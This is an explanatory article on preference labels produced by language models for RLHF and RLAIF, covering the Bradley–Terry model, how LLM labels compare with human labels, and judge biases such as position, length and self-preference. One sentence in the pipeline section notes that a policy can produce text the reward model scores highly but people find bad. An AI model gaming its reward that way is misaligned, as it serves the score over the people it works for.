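# Preference labels made by language models: how accurate they are, why they are still useful, and why two outputs of one prompt are hard to rank

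## How pairwise preference labels are made and used

A preference label records which of two outputs, or complete answers from a language model to a prompt, is better. Developers train language models on many thousands of these labels to instill qualities that nobody knows how to write as a formula, such as helpfulness, tact, and the ability to capture the main point in a summary. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert gives another reason to use comparisons, which is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one, for both people and models.

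The labeler is the person or model that supplies the label. At first, labelers were always people, so the training method was called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic then used a language model for part of the labeling. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) called this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) in *Constitutional AI*, and it has since become a default method. A label produced by a language model is called a synthetic label. Much of the appeal of synthetic labels is their price. Lambert estimates that, as of 2026, a human label costs a dollar or more and a synthetic one costs less than a cent.

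### One pair, from prompt to policy

Suppose the task is to summarize a long Reddit post. A language model writes by sampling one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a probability distribution, so running it twice on the same prompt usually produces a pair of different summaries. This model is often the one being trained, called the policy. A labeler reads both summaries and picks the better one.

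The label is only relative. The chosen summary is better than the other, but both may be poor or both may be fine. Labels can also leave out how strongly the labeler preferred one output. In some early work, people marked their preference on an eight-step scale, from one output being much better to the other being much better. But, as Lambert explains, the developers reduced each mark to a choice between the two before training, which made an easy decision indistinguishable from a near tie.

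To use the labels, developers train a reward model. This is typically a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt and an output into a single number, the score. What connects scores to labels is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952. It takes the chance that a labeler prefers output A to output B to be the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

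$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that A is preferred is about 0.69. Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability, because the formula uses only the difference. Equal scores always give 0.5. Under this formula, some labels will favor the lower-scored output, and their share grows as the two scores get closer.

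During training, each label changes the reward model's scores for the two outputs in its pair. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the chosen output, so in the example it is 0.37 if the label is A and 1.17 if it is B. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap between the scores has size 0.31 for label A, which widens the gap, and 0.69 for label B, which narrows it. The unexpected label therefore has more than twice as strong an effect on the scores as the expected one, whether or not it is correct.

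The rest of training needs no labeler. The policy writes an output for a new prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (often PPO, proximal policy optimization) shifts the policy toward outputs that score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score for drifting far from the starting model, because otherwise the policy can produce text that the reward model scores highly but people find bad. In this setup, the labels affect the policy only through the pattern the reward model learned from all of them together, including any errors.

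Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, good or bad, without a reward model. Its updates make the policy favor the chosen output over the rejected one. *Learning from Preferences*, Thinking Machines' guide for developers, describes DPO as the option that is simpler and needs less compute. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it replaces the learned score with how much more probable the policy makes an output than the starting model did, on a logarithmic scale.

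### How a language model labels a pair

RLAIF keeps most of this pipeline but uses a language model as the labeler. Bai and colleagues wrote each pair as a multiple-choice question with options (A) and (B), put a principle above it, such as "choose the less harmful response", and used the probabilities that a language model gave to the two letters to label the pair. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2024), a Google study, describes a version that also accounts for the order of the options. The following example applies that version to the pair of summaries, with invented numbers.

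1. The prompt to the labeler opens with instructions. These range from a bare question about which summary is better to guidelines of the kind that human raters get. A few worked examples may follow.
2. Next come the post and both summaries, numbered 1 and 2, so that the labeler has everything in its context at once. The prompt breaks off at "Preferred Response=".
3. The developers read off the probabilities of "1" and "2" as the next token. If these are 0.42 and 0.18, with the rest spread over other tokens, rescaling them to sum to one gives 0.70 for summary A and 0.30 for summary B.
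4. The developers ask again with the summaries in the opposite order. This time A, now in second place, gets 0.56.
5. The average of the two runs is the label: 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B.

The second run swaps the two outputs because language models tend to favor an output for its position. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that this tendency is strongest when the quality gap, the true difference in quality between the two outputs, is small. Newer work still uses the swap, sometimes as a test. For example, *ConsistRM* (2026) counts a judgment as correct only if it holds in both orders.

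A label such as 0.63 for A and 0.37 for B is a soft label. A hard label records only the winner, as 1 for A and 0 for B. Training on the soft label moves the difference between the reward model's scores for A and B toward 0.53, the value at which the Bradley–Terry formula returns 0.63, and reduces the difference if it grows larger. Training on the hard label pushes the scores apart without limit, and equally hard whether A was barely preferred or clearly better. Bai and colleagues got much better results from soft labels, judging by their own impression of the trained models. They suspected this was because their labeler was well calibrated, so that answers it gave a probability of 70 percent were right roughly 70 percent of the time.

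Reading the answer directly from the next token is the older method. Lambert reports that current labelers usually write out their reasoning before choosing, and *Think Twice* (2025) describes reward models that treat judging as a reasoning task and use extra computation on it before scoring. Lee and colleagues had already tried a simple two-step version. They first asked the labeler to explain which summary was better, then appended the explanation to the prompt and read off "1" and "2" as before.

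When a labeler reasons before it answers, its explanation has usually named a winner by the end, so the soft label gives that answer a probability near 100 percent even when the two outputs are close in quality. Bai and colleagues therefore clamped the probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent, which turned a label near 100 percent into 60 percent. This worked better than clamping to between 20 and 80 percent or not clamping at all.

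Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured how much the distribution narrows when the model reasons first. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, pick the better of two outputs on RewardBench, a test set of pairs with known preferred answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of its verdicts averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. The effect of reasoning on accuracy seems to depend on the labeler. Using the full distribution in both cases, GPT-4o's agreement with the RewardBench labels fell from 90.5 percent without reasoning to 88.6 percent with it, while that of the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B rose from 68.6 to 74.2 percent. Neither model is current, and the effect may well differ for labelers trained to reason. Sampling several lines of reasoning from such a labeler and averaging the verdicts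 gives a proper soft label, but takes several times as much compute.

### Where the two outputs come from

The two outputs in a preference pair most commonly come from sampling one model twice, independently, with the same prompt. This is called a same-prompt pair. Bai and colleagues drew their pairs from the model they went on to train, because they expected a reward model to do best on text similar to what it learned from. Lambert treats this as general practice but adds that the need for it is not well documented.

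The outputs can also come from different models. Many of the summary pairs Lee and colleagues worked with came from two different policies. The widely used UltraFeedback dataset takes outputs from a pool of models and pairs the highest-rated output for a prompt with a random lower-rated one.

The two outputs can also come from different prompts. Lambert's example is a short poem about a goldfish in which every sentence must start with the letter g. A developer prompts a model once with that constraint and once without it, then stores both poems as responses to the prompt with the constraint. The poem written with the constraint is automatically labeled as the chosen one, without any comparison. *RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to broader qualities such as harmlessness, using one prompt that asks for a harmless answer and one that asks for a harmful answer.

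### The claim under examination

Labels can go wrong in two ways that affect training very differently. One is label noise, random errors that tend to cancel out over many pairs. Yang and colleagues give an example from LLaMA-7B, a small Meta model they used as a labeler. A user wants to spread an insulting claim about someone, and both outputs give advice on how to do it. The model gave the outputs scores of 0.422 and 0.577. There is no evident reason for this preference, and the opposite preference would not have been clearly wrong either. Even so, the preference was stronger than in about 60 percent of the pairs the model labeled.

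Labeler bias consists of errors that consistently favor the same feature, so they do not cancel out. Human labelers are biased too. Bai and colleagues recount that in Anthropic's earlier work, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, and the resulting assistant could get stuck giving evasive replies for the rest of a conversation. Collecting more labels from the same workers would have reinforced this behavior.

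The claim that the following sections test comes from the introduction to *RLCD*. Yang and colleagues write there that synthetic labels are "somewhat noisier than human labels". Using one prompt for both outputs makes this worse, they argue, because the outputs are then often "of very similar quality and thus hard to differentiate", and label noise can swamp the training signal. Yet they also grant that developers had already used RLAIF successfully in practice. That makes four separate statements:

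- Synthetic labels are noisier than human ones.
- Same-prompt pairs are often close in quality.
- This closeness makes the noise worse.
- The labels are useful all the same.

The comparison with human labels is introduced with "of course" and has no citation. "Noisier" could mean wrong more often for any reason, which is a claim about accuracy. It could also mean having more random error, as distinct from bias, but that would conflict with Lambert's rule of thumb that human data is "high-noise and low-bias" and synthetic preference data is "low-noise and high-bias". The labelers in the *RLCD* experiments were LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-30B, base models not trained to follow instructions, so some of the disagreement may arise because the two claims are about different models.

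## How LLM labels compare with human labels

On RewardBench, GPT-4o picked the preferred answer in about nine pairs out of ten. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) evaluated the same model on pairs from MT-Bench, a 2023 set of questions for chat assistants, where it matched the majority vote of human experts only 68 percent of the time. The two benchmarks differ in both their pairs and their references. RewardBench has one known answer per pair, while MT-Bench has the opinions of three experts, who could also declare a tie. Any two of those experts gave the same label only 66 percent of the time, which limits how closely any labeler can match them. The accuracy of a large language model (LLM) is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the reference was and how well a person would have done against it.

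### The choice of reference

The reference for a preference label can be one person's choice, the majority choice of several people, an expert's choice, or an answer that a program can check, such as the solution to a math problem. To see how much this matters, take pairs in which one output really is better. A labeler picks it with probability $a$, and the person who supplies the reference picks it with probability $h$. If their mistakes are independent, both are right with probability $ah$ and both are wrong with probability $(1-a)(1-h)$. There are only two options, so two wrong labels are the same label and also count as agreement:

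$$\text{agreement} = ah + (1-a)(1-h)$$

If two people each label 80 percent of pairs correctly and their errors are independent, they agree on 68 percent of pairs (64 percent where both are right and 4 percent where both are wrong). Under the same assumption, a model that is right 90 percent of the time agrees with one of them on 74 percent of pairs (72 percent where both are right and 2 percent where both are wrong). Reporting that 74 percent as the model's accuracy understates it, because the person is wrong on 18 of the 26 pairs in every 100 where the two disagree.

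The following table shows the scores of this model and this person against four references. The expert's 95 percent is invented, and the person in the last column is not one of the three voters.

| Reference | How often the reference is right | Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | Score of a person who is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 80% | 74% | 68% |
| Majority of three people | 90% | 82% | 74% |
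| An expert | 95% | 86% | 77% |
| A checkable answer | 100% | 90% | 80% |

The model leads the person by ten points against a checkable answer, but only by six against one person's label. A noisy reference lowers both scores and squeezes them together. Rearranging the formula shows by how much:

$$2 \cdot \text{agreement} - 1 = (2a-1)(2h-1)$$

When $h$ is 0.8, the second factor is 0.6, so a ten-point gain in accuracy adds six points of agreement. We can also use the equation to estimate people's accuracy from how often they agree. If two equally good people agree on 68 percent of pairs, then $(2h-1)^2$ is 0.36 and each of them is right 80 percent of the time. Even a perfect labeler would agree with either of them on only 80 percent of pairs.

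The weak point in estimating accuracy from agreement is the assumption that mistakes are independent. Suppose that half the pairs are so easy that everyone gets them right, and that on the other half each person is right 60 percent of the time. Each person is then right 80 percent of the time overall, but two people agree on 76 percent of pairs, instead of the 68 percent expected if their mistakes were independent. Working backwards from 76 percent would give an accuracy of 86 percent, which is too high. Agreement also rises when labelers share a preference for something irrelevant, such as length. Accuracies estimated from agreement are therefore rough and probably too high.

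### Mistakes and differences in taste

The formula also assumes that every pair has a better output, which is false for some pairs. If 60 percent of readers want a short summary, 40 percent want a detailed one, and nobody misjudges which summary suits them, two readers picked at random will agree 52 percent of the time. That is barely better than coin flips, even though the labels contain no errors. A model that always picks the short summary would match a random reader 60 percent of the time, which is the highest rate possible. The same model would match the majority vote of a large panel close to 100 percent of the time.

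Agreement rates alone cannot distinguish real differences in taste from careless labeling. "Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena" describes a test that helps separate them. Whenever an expert's choice differed from GPT-4's, the expert was shown GPT-4's verdict and explanation and asked whether they were reasonable. In 34 percent of cases the expert was willing to switch, in effect admitting a mistake. In another 41 percent the expert found GPT-4's view reasonable but kept the original choice, and these cases are the most likely to reflect real differences in taste. In the remaining quarter the expert rejected GPT-4's view. Some of the experts who switched may have been persuaded by a fluent argument, since they saw a case for GPT-4's choice and none for their own, so 34 percent is probably an overestimate of human error on these pairs.

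Vague instructions are another source of disagreement. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, classified political texts by hand according to written rules. On one task, their agreement was only about 0.27 by Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. After they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases, they classified the same texts again and agreement rose to 0.64. Other people might have improved less, because these labelers already knew the texts and had written the new rules themselves. Still, the size of the increase suggests that much of the original disagreement came from the original rules. Preference labeling is more prone to this problem than text classification, because each labeler who is asked "which output is better?" has to decide what "better" means.

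### The measurements of 2023 and 2024

Lee and colleagues measured how often PaLM 2, a Google model family from 2023, chose the same output as a person. They first rounded every soft label to a hard one, so a probability of 0.51 for the person's choice counted as much as 0.99. With the best prompt for each task, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label on 78.0 percent of summary pairs, 69.1 percent of pairs judged for helpfulness and 72.1 percent of pairs judged for harmlessness.

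Careful prompting contributed little to this agreement. A bare question with no examples gave 76.1, 67.8 and 69.4 percent, and adding eight worked examples to the detailed summary instructions cut agreement from 77.4 to 69.8 percent. Labeler size mattered far more. On summaries, agreement fell from 78.0 percent with the largest model to 73.8 percent with the small model and 62.7 percent with the extra-small one. Yang and colleagues remarked on noisy labels in the same period, but their LLaMA labelers lacked the instruction tuning that even the extra-small PaLM 2 had received.

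The 78.0 percent for summaries covers only pairs on which the human labeler was highly confident, meaning a mark of 1, 2, 8 or 9 on a nine-point scale. Lee and colleagues compared it with an earlier estimate that people agree with each other on 73 to 77 percent of pairs in the same dataset, and concluded that the model performs well in absolute terms. But that estimate was for the dataset in general, including unclear pairs.

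By the formula, the model's estimated accuracy depends on how often people agree with each other. If people agree on 75 percent of pairs, each person is right about 85 percent of the time, and a model that agrees with them on 78 percent is right about 90 percent of the time. Suppose instead that people agree on 85 percent of the confident pairs, which is a plausible guess. Each person is then right about 92 percent of the time, and the same 78 percent puts the model at about 83 percent, well below people rather than above them. Lee and colleagues give no human agreement figure for helpfulness or harmlessness, so it is hard to tell from those two results whether the model is more or less accurate than people.

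MT-Bench allows a fairer comparison because people and models judged answers to the same questions. It has 80 questions, each with a follow-up, answered by six models. Its 58 human labelers, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes. On the opening questions, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a human labeler on 85 percent of votes, while two human labelers agreed on 81 percent. By the formula, these rates would make each person right about 89 percent of the time and GPT-4 about 94 percent.

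Leaving out ties favors GPT-4, because it judged each pair in both orders and any change in its answer was recorded as a tie. The 85 percent therefore omits the pairs on which GPT-4 contradicted itself. With ties included, agreement was 66 percent between GPT-4 and people and 63 percent between people. On the follow-up questions, the same figures were 66 and 67 percent, so GPT-4 had no lead.

The effect is clearer for weaker labelers. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous models, GPT-3.5 agreed with users on 83 percent of votes without ties and GPT-4 on 87 percent. With ties included, the figures were 54 and 64 percent. GPT-3.5 was nearly as good as GPT-4 when it gave a consistent answer, but it gave one less often. The figures without ties are more relevant to a developer who can discard inconsistent labels, while those with ties matter more if every pair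 needs a label.

These averages also mix easy comparisons with hard ones. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and people agreed on about 70 percent of votes when the two models had similar win rates, and agreement rose to nearly 100 percent as the difference in win rates grew. Many MT-Bench pairs compare a strong model with a much weaker one. This never happens when both outputs come from a single policy, so 70 percent is a better guide than 85 percent for labels on those pairs.

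AlpacaFarm, a simulator that Stanford researchers released in 2023, uses LLM labels in place of crowd workers' labels in experiments. Its developers wanted the LLM labels to vary as much as those of crowd workers, so they spread the work over 13 combinations of models and prompts to imitate differences between people. They then flipped a quarter of the labels at random. This halves the term $2a-1$ in the formula, so a labeler that had been right 90 percent of the time would now be right 70 percent of the time. The developers would not have needed to add random error if LLM labels already had more of it than human labels.

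### Experts, crowd workers and models

Human labels can come from trained specialists or from people paid small sums to click through tasks, and a model's accuracy can fall between the two. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, appear to show that models are less accurate than both groups. They write that human raters agree with domain experts about 70 percent of the time, while AI labelers agree with them about 64 percent of the time.

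Details in the paper's appendix undermine the comparison. The 70 percent figure comes from two groups who judged 209 pairs of outputs from Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model. One group was highly educated in-house raters with several rounds of training, and the other was people hired from the general public. Each rater could call the first output better, worse or the same. The groups chose opposite winners in only 4.5 percent of pairs, so most of their disagreements involved one group rating the two outputs the same.

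The 64 percent figure comes from 85 pairs judged by a pipeline built mainly on GPT-4. Company staff had chosen these pairs mostly because the two human groups disagreed about them, which made them a harder test. The pipeline agreed with the experts more often (64 percent of the time) than with the public raters (44 percent).

Whether GPT-4 was the better substitute for an expert overall depends on the undisputed pairs, where the experts and the public raters agree, and this sample mostly left those out. If the 64 percent held for all disputed pairs, GPT-4 would match the public raters overall by agreeing with the experts on about 73 percent of the undisputed pairs, which should be easy when both human groups agree. But the sample had only 85 pairs, so each of the two percentages could be off by ten points.

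Nakamura and colleagues compared all three kinds of labeler more carefully, though on text classification instead of preferences. They took one concept, such as negative campaigning or moral rhetoric, from each of 14 published political science studies and drew 100 texts per study. The three researchers, all doctoral students, and 13 LLMs independently labeled every text using the same written rules. In the seven studies where the human coders agreed more, their average alpha was 0.61, and every model except the oldest, Mistral 7B, had an alpha between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven studies, the human coders' alpha was 0.28, and the same models had alphas between 0.29 and 0.44 with them.

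A group of 165 crowd workers also labeled a subset of 20 texts per study. They agreed with the three coders substantially less than the models did, in both the easier and the harder studies. This comparison is the most relevant one for a developer who would otherwise buy labels from a crowd platform.

The study favors the models in two ways. The human coders had no training on the rules and never discussed difficult cases, so an experienced team would probably have agreed more. GPT-5.5 also helped draft the rules, which may have made them easier for LLMs to apply. This second problem is less serious because a separate check with three sets of original, more detailed rules gave the same main findings.

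People and models have difficulty with the same texts, which counts against the assumption that their mistakes are independent. Nakamura and colleagues repeatedly set one human coder aside and checked whether the other two agreed. In the studies with higher human agreement, the models matched the held-out coder on about 89 percent of texts when the other two agreed, and on about 66 percent when they split. If preference labels behave similarly, which seems likely, an LLM will disagree with people mostly on close pairs, where a second person would often have disagreed too.

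### When the human labels come from AI

All these comparisons assume that a human label records a person's judgment, but *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) gives reason to doubt it. Cox obtained internal documents and spoke to three contractors whose work for OpenAI includes rating and criticizing ChatGPT's answers. The rules forbid contractors to use AI. Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for it, and one said this happened all the time. Another shared what appeared to be a termination letter and admitted using AI. Mercor, a company that employs some of these contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it catches.

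It is difficult to detect when contractors use AI. According to the documents, people who check contractors' work should avoid automated AI detectors, because these are unreliable, and should judge the overall pattern instead, including signs such as repetitive wording and suspiciously fast work. Wording can reveal AI use in a written critique, but a preference label is a single click, with no wording to check.

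A fourth contractor, who has rated outputs for several AI companies, reported either picking an output at random or deliberately picking the worst one.

Measured agreement between a model and human raters rises when raters copy the model's answers and falls when they click at random. The model in the earlier example is right 90 percent of the time and agrees with a person on 74 percent of pairs. If a tenth of the human labels are copied from that model, measured agreement rises to about 77 percent, and if a tenth are random clicks, it falls to about 72 percent. The model is equally accurate in both cases. Copying also raises measured agreement between human raters if they consult similar models.

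Cox's evidence is interviews and documents, so it shows that these things happen but not how often. Some evidence suggests that the problem is small elsewhere. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes a study by Prolific, a company that supplies participants for online surveys. The study concluded that chatbots were not yet infiltrating survey data. However, its participants already had high approval ratings, and answering a survey is different work from rating outputs all day. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who had warned about the problem in his own research, told Retraction Watch that Prolific has a financial stake in the result and that outsiders cannot verify it because the company has not given them access to its detection tool.

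### Where people are still ahead

An agreement figure does not settle whether a model can take a person's place, because there is no agreed score at which it becomes good enough. Calderon and colleagues turned the question into a statistical test that compares the model with each human labeler in turn:

1. Set one person aside.
2. For each item, check how well the model's label matches the labels of the remaining people, and how well the absent person's label matches them.
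3. Count how often the model does at least as well as the person, and how often the person does at least as well as the model. An item on which they do equally well counts for both.
4. Allow the model some slack for being cheaper: 10 percentage points against crowd workers and 20 against experts. If its share, with the slack, is significantly higher than the person's, it beats that person.
5. Repeat for everyone. A model that beats at least half of the people passes.

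On nine of ten datasets, at least one of six models passed with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, the only dataset made up of comparisons between outputs. Calderon and colleagues report that with a plain prompt, no model beat any of the three experts there. GPT-4o matched or beat the expert who was set aside on 77 percent of items, but that expert must have matched or beaten GPT-4o often enough to cancel this out. Most items also had labels from only two experts, so setting one aside left only one person to compare with. A model that fails has not been shown to be as good as a person, but this doesn't mean it is worse.

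The same tests show that a model can do well on some aspects of a domain and poorly on others. Experts had rated ten aspects of the emotional support that LLMs offered to queer teenagers. Every model passed on sensitivity, but none passed on four of the other aspects. Many of the aspects that models struggled with required more emotional intelligence or a better understanding of context. With images of skin lesions, the models passed on features that involve color but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

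Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) updated the method in *AltRA-Test*, using 18 newer and older models and 20 datasets. Their version needs at least three human labels per item, but the same people don't have to label every item, so it suits preference data. It draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the model's label, and checks whether the panel's alpha falls. The model passes if disagreement grows by no more than 10 percent, with allowance for chance. The researchers also checked the test on photographs with known contents, which people labelled correctly 94 percent of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

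The models passed in 35.3 percent of model-dataset combinations when asked to reason before answering, and in 47.3 percent when the best prompt was used for each combination. A model's general reputation appears to be a poor guide to how well it labels. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one prompt on 16 of 20 datasets, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra passed on only 8 of 17, the same as Gemma-3-12B, a small open-weight model. Llama-3.1-8B passed on 2 of 12.

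One of the datasets, MultiPref, contains people's preferences between outputs written by language models. Agreement among its human labelers, measured by alpha, is 0.28. Replacing a human label with one from Gemini 3.1 Pro raised alpha to 0.33, so the model agreed with the people better than they agreed with one another. Using a label from GPT-5.6 Terra instead lowered alpha from 0.28 to 0.24, and using one from Llama-3.1-8B lowered it to 0.12.

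These shifts look small because two of the three labels on each panel are still human. Treating the panel's alpha as the average over its three pairs of labelers, two of which include the model, roughly corrects for this. If there are only two possible labels and they are equally common, alpha equals $2 \cdot \text{agreement} - 1$, and the earlier formula gives accuracies of about 76 percent for people, 84 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 54 for Llama-3.1-8B. Accuracy here means agreement with whatever the human labelers have in common. MultiPref's labels may not fit these assumptions well, so the order of the four is more trustworthy than the numbers.

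On this evidence, it was reasonable to say that synthetic labels were noisier than human ones for the small models of 2023, and it still is for small models today, but it is no longer true in general. At classifying texts by written rules, recent models are about as good as careful but untrained human coders and now better than crowd workers. On MultiPref, the best model labeler also seems to be better than the typical human rater.

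The gap can still be wide on some kinds of judgment. In a dataset on persuasion, human alpha was 0.31, and it was at most 0.18 when the panel included a model's label. In a dataset on loneliness, people agreed almost perfectly, with an alpha of 0.90, but including the best model's label lowered it to 0.61. No model passed on either dataset with any prompt. Since people agreed so closely about loneliness, the models' failure there can't be explained by the question having no clear answer.

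People agree so little on some preferences that a gap between LLM and human labels can hardly be measured. When people compared generated images, videos or speech, their alpha ranged from 0.01 to 0.12. In simulations by Omar and colleagues, a labeler that answered at random began to pass the test once human alpha dropped below 0.1. They therefore advise against running the test when human alpha is under 0.2.

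## Where LLM labelers go wrong

An agreement rate measures how often a labeler is wrong but not why, and the cause of an error affects how much it harms training. A reward model scores one output at a time. If the labeler favors long outputs, the reward model can learn to reward length, because length is visible in the output. These errors act as labeler bias. If the labeler favors whichever output it saw first, and the order was random, nothing in either output shows which came first, so the reward model can't learn a pattern from the errors and they act as label noise.

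### Position

A labeler has position bias when its label depends on the order in which the two answers are presented. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports results for three small models on 1,120 pairs of answers, each judged in both orders. The judgment of which answer was better differed between the two orders on 76 percent of pairs for Llama3-8B, 44 percent for Qwen-3-4B and 25 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite.

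*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same position bias in larger models. Four LLMs summarized 200 science articles from the Guardian, and four LLMs compared the summaries. When a labeler had to name a winner, it picked the same slot in both orders on 24 to 53 percent of pairs, depending on the labeler and the prompt. Suppose a labeler at the top of that range sees each pair once, in random order, and one output in every pair is better. It will pick the worse output in about half of those 53 percent of pairs, so position alone will make about 26 in 100 labels wrong.

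A simple model shows what judging each pair twice does about this. Let $d$ be the labeler's margin for A over B, on the same scale as the scores in the Bradley–Terry formula, and let $b$ be a fixed bonus for whichever output comes first:

$$P(\text{picks A, shown first}) = \sigma(d+b), \qquad P(\text{picks A, shown second}) = \sigma(d-b)$$

If the bonus for the first slot is larger than the margin between the two outputs, the first slot is the more probable verdict in both orders. The two verdicts then contradict each other, and the developer can record a tie. If the margin is larger, the same output wins both times and the label stands.

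With soft labels, the developer averages the two probabilities. When the margin is zero, the average is 0.5, whatever the bonus. When the margin is 1 and the bonus is 2, the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.27, and their average is 0.61. A labeler without position bias would have given 0.73. The swap therefore stops the label from favoring a slot, but a strong position bias still pulls the label toward 0.5. Averaging the log-odds instead of the probabilities would recover the margin exactly if the bonus is the same for every pair.

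The position a labeler favors can change with the prompt. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports that when order decided GPT-4o-mini's verdict on a set of summaries, the second summary won about ten times as often as the first. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Zarei and colleagues tested one possible reason by moving the article from before the summaries to after them. In seven of eight combinations of labeler and layout, the labeler favored the summary next to the article. DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, favored the first summary when the article came first and the second when it came last. But GPT-4o-mini favored the second summary in both layouts, so the layout can't be the whole explanation.

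Newer and larger models tend to have less position bias, though there are exceptions. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) measured how far each of 21 labelers was from choosing the first output half the time on MT-Bench. The difference was 0.004 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, 0.083 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and 0.192 for Alibaba's small Qwen 3 8B. This measure doesn't detect labelers that contradict themselves when the outputs are swapped if they favor the first position as often as the second.

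*Tampered ML* (2026) suggests that the order of two outputs can change a labeler's choice even when the labeler can identify a flaw in one of them. The labelers compared an original machine learning research design with a version containing a planted flaw. Capable models often chose the original in one order and the flawed version in the other. In those cases, their explanations for the correct choice identified the flaw more than 86 percent of the time.

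Developers can also let the labeler declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues combined this option with a prompt that made the labeler reflect on each criterion separately, and disagreement between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent. Even without these measures, position bias acts mostly as label noise if the order is random. It becomes labeler bias if the pipeline always puts one kind of output first, such as the newer model's.

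### Length and style

In the same experiment, the longer summary won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. A longer summary can cover more of the article, so that figure alone doesn't prove bias. Zarei and colleagues then set a target of a tenth of the article's length for every summary. A program counted the words and sent each summary back for rewriting until it was close to the target. The longer summary still won 57 percent of the time.

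Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, found that length strongly affected how medical answers were ranked. Among eight answers to the same question, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher, after they adjusted for which model wrote it and where it appeared. They also cite an experiment in which some labelers gave long answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions.

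Other studies measured a much smaller length bias. Norman and colleagues found a correlation below 0.011 between length and verdict for all 21 of their labelers, and concluded that this bias has largely faded since 2023. In *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), the longer response won 53.7 percent of comparisons. The results probably differ in part because length has more influence when the outputs are otherwise similar, as the summaries were. A correlation near zero is also hard to interpret, because even an unbiased labeler would show some correlation when better answers are longer, as they often are.

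*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of length alone by having a model pad the worse answer in pairs where the right answer was checkable. The verdicts of Qwen 3 4B, a small model, were consistent in only 74 percent of cases. Padding can therefore mislead a labeler, but the test is worth repeating with whichever labeler a developer plans to use.

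LLM labelers tend to mistake polish for quality, and their preference for longer answers is one part of this. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) used ChatGPT as a labeler and observed that it gave higher scores to detailed, stylistically appealing answers, even on problems where correctness should have come first. These errors act as labeler bias because length and style are properties of the output itself.

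### Self-preference

Self-preference is a labeler's tendency to favor outputs like its own. It is hard to measure, because a model that often picks its own output may just write better ones. Ansari and colleagues dealt with this by comparing different models' rankings of the same answer. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practicing doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers to a question without being told which model wrote them. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven models did. The effect ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

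Showing the models who wrote each answer reduced self-preference slightly, by 0.09 places. Self-preference therefore doesn't depend on being told who wrote an answer, and Ansari and colleagues think it more likely comes from shared style, formatting or ways of reasoning. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so some models may rank their own answers more accurately than the other models do.

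Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, found that models can also be biased against their own answers. They tested 20 models on pairs of answers that two other models had scored as almost equal. They showed each pair in both orders and counted how often a model picked its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it picked a given answer both times when neither was its own. LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, picked its own answer 74 percent of the time, against a baseline of 43 percent. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 19 and 42 percent. Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three were close to neutral.

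Stronger models did not judge their own answers more neutrally. Thirteen of the 20 models picked the better answer at least 80 percent of the time when the difference was obvious. Six of these clearly favored their own answers, four clearly disfavored them, and only three were close to neutral. The results of Ansari and colleagues also show no simple relationship between ability and this bias. Claude Opus 5 wrote the highest-ranked answers by a wide margin and had the fourth-largest bias of the eight models.

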